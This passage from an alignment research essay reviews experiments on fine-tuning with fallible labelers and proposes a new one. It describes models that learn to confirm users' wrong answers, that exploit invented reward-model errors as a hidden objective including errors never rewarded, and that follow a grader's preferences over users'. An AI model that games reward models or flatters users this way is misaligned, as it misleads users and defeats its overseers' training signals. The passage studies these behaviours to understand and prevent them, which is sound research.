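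Canavan and colleagues also cite *Critique Fine-Tuning* (Wang, Yue and Chen, 2025) as evidence that training on people's mistakes can make a model worse than its base model. Wang, Yue and Chen fine-tuned three base models on 50,000 unchecked answers to questions from educational websites, mostly about mathematics. They compared this with training on answers that GPT-4o had judged correct, and with training on GPT-4o's critiques of the unchecked answers. The table gives average scores on six mathematics tests.

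| Base model | Before fine-tuning | Unchecked answers | Answers judged correct | Critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 20.3% | 16.1% | 21.8% | 27.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.4% | 20.2% | 38.2% | 48.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 37.8% | 35.1% | 40.4% | 57.1% |

All three models got worse when fine-tuned on the unchecked answers. Qwen2.5-7B dropped the most, from 85% to 60% on GSM8K. So these models did not simply keep using their existing ability when the training answers were unreliable.

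It is less clear that human error was responsible. Other language models had extracted and rewritten the answers, and Wang and colleagues attribute much of the noise to this unchecked process. In one place they put the error rate at over 50%, but elsewhere they report that GPT-4o judged about 56% of the answers in the critique set correct. The checked answers also came from a different selection of questions. The scores don't show whether the models repeated particular mistakes from the training answers or just became worse at mathematics.

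Burns and colleagues suggested a more direct test in which third graders label the data for a strong model. Children's errors are human, and adults can check the answers. Pretraining text also contains a good deal about how children reason, so the strong model might predict children's labels more easily than those of a small language model.

### Telling the model about the labeler

A developer can also make a labeler's habits predictable by describing them in the training prompts. Surprisingly, this can lead the model to copy those habits less if the developer removes the description after training.

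In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained Gemma 2B Instruct on problems about greatest common divisors in which the user always proposed the correct answer. The training replies praised the user, confirmed the answer and then worked through the problem. These replies fit two rules equally well, "confirm correct answers" and "confirm whatever the user says". When users later proposed wrong answers, the trained model tended to confirm those too.

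The researchers then added a statement to the training prompts that the user was correct, and left it out when testing. Most versions made the model less likely to confirm wrong answers, but "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than "Respond as if the above solution is correct".

Another of their experiments comes closer to describing a labeler's bias. They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct to score restaurant reviews and tested it on reviews with the opposite pattern from the training data. In the training data, all reviews that mentioned ambiance had high scores and all others had low ones. When they told the model during training to give higher scores to reviews that mention ambiance, the best wording of that instruction recovered most of the lost accuracy. Specific descriptions worked better than vague ones, and naming the wrong topic worked much worse.

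A plausible explanation is that the instruction already accounts for the pattern in the labels, so the model can fit them with less change to how it behaves without the instruction. A developer who knew that a labeler believed in folklore might therefore state this in the training prompts and leave it out after training. This would not help with errors nobody has noticed. Also, the restaurant scores were genuine ratings that the researchers had selected to create a pattern, not a labeler's mistakes.

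Labels can also identify a familiar kind of person without any description, as in the bird-name experiment mentioned earlier from *Weird Generalization & Inductive Backdoors*, by Betley, Cocola and colleagues. One explanation for the result is that the pretraining text contains many nineteenth-century speakers but nobody who sounds like one only when naming birds. In an online comment, Saarikivi says this is almost certainly true and proposes mixing modern answers on other subjects into the training data to see what changes.

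### Training on documents about the grader

The experiments that come closest to changing what pretraining teaches a model about its labeler train the model on invented documents. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues made up 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as scoring recipes higher if they contain chocolate. They continued pretraining a model on articles, memos and other documents that described these errors, then trained it to exploit 47 of the errors and held out the other five.

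The documents alone hardly changed how often the model exploited the errors. After the second stage, it exploited the 47 errors that the training had rewarded much more often, and also the five that it had never rewarded. It even exploited new errors that were described only in a prompt. The model had therefore learned something close to "do what reward models like" and used its knowledge of reward models to infer which responses they would score highly. Anthropic has since used the same training stages on Llama 3.3 70B.

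This result is the clearest sign that training with a fallible labeler is dangerous. The model's knowledge of the grader was harmless until training rewarded using it, and then the model also catered to errors that no label had shown. But Marks and colleagues designed the training to produce this result. It repeatedly rewarded the errors, so "give a good answer" fitted the training signal poorly. The truth competes much more strongly with the labeler's judgment when the labeler is right nine times in ten, because it then fits most of the labels.

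*Measuring Reward Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) adds better controls by training two copies of a model on different documents. In one copy's documents, the automated grader rewards one style of code and the developer prefers another. The other copy's documents swap the two preferences. The difference between the copies' code shows whose preference the model follows. Mentioning a style more often can't produce this difference, because both sets of documents mention both styles.

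The researchers applied this to several stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3, before any safety training. Reinforcement learning on a grader's scores made the model increasingly follow the grader's supposed preferences over those of the user or the developer. Comparisons that did not involve the grader changed much less. The preferences concerned matters such as quotation marks, which have no true answer for the grader to get wrong. On some later tests, however, the model's honesty also depended on what it had read about the grader.

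### An experiment that varies exposure to the labeler

All of these experiments change something besides how familiar the model is with its labeler. Burns and colleagues' label sets also differ in their pattern of errors, and their prompt test supplies the answer itself. GENIES has no particular labeler, and the experiment that used documents about reward models also included training that deliberately rewarded errors.

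To isolate familiarity, researchers could keep the labels the same and vary only what the model has read. They would need two real people, here called Ruth and Omar, who are equally accurate but have different misconceptions:

1. Make three copies of a base model. Continue pretraining one on text by and about Ruth, one on a similar amount about Omar, and one on text about neither.
2. Leave the beliefs reserved for testing out of all the documents. Include enough of each person's other opinions to reveal the habits behind those beliefs.
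3. Check that each copy can predict the person it has read about when the prompt gives that person's name, and that all three copies answer factual questions equally well.
4. Fine-tune all three copies on the same verdicts from Ruth, without mentioning Ruth in the prompts.
5. Test them on new statements where the truth, popular belief, Ruth's opinion and Omar's opinion differ.

The documents should present the two people's mistakes as mistakes. Otherwise the documents could change what the model treats as true, as fabricated documents about baking temperatures did in Slocum and colleagues' experiment.

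Because the labels were identical, if the copy that had read about Ruth repeated more of her unseen errors than the other two, familiarity with her would be the likely cause. Repeating the experiment with Omar's verdicts should then reverse the result. Errors common to all three copies would have another source, such as popular belief or what can be learned about Ruth from the labels.

Researchers could also vary the number of documents and labels. In the earlier example, if the documents reduced truth's head start from 100 bits to 10, the model should switch to Ruth's judgment after about 21 labels instead of 213. If the model could predict Ruth well by name but switched no sooner, then predicting a labeler well would not be enough to make the labeler's judgment salient.

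Researchers could train another group of copies with Ruth's verdict in every prompt, then leave it out of half the test prompts. This would show whether a student that has learned to repeat a verdict also learns to predict one.

Even this experiment would be an imperfect substitute for varying the original pretraining data, because documents concentrated just before fine-tuning may make Ruth more prominent than the same text scattered through trillions of words. Researchers could check this by mixing the documents into a smaller model's pretraining data from the start.
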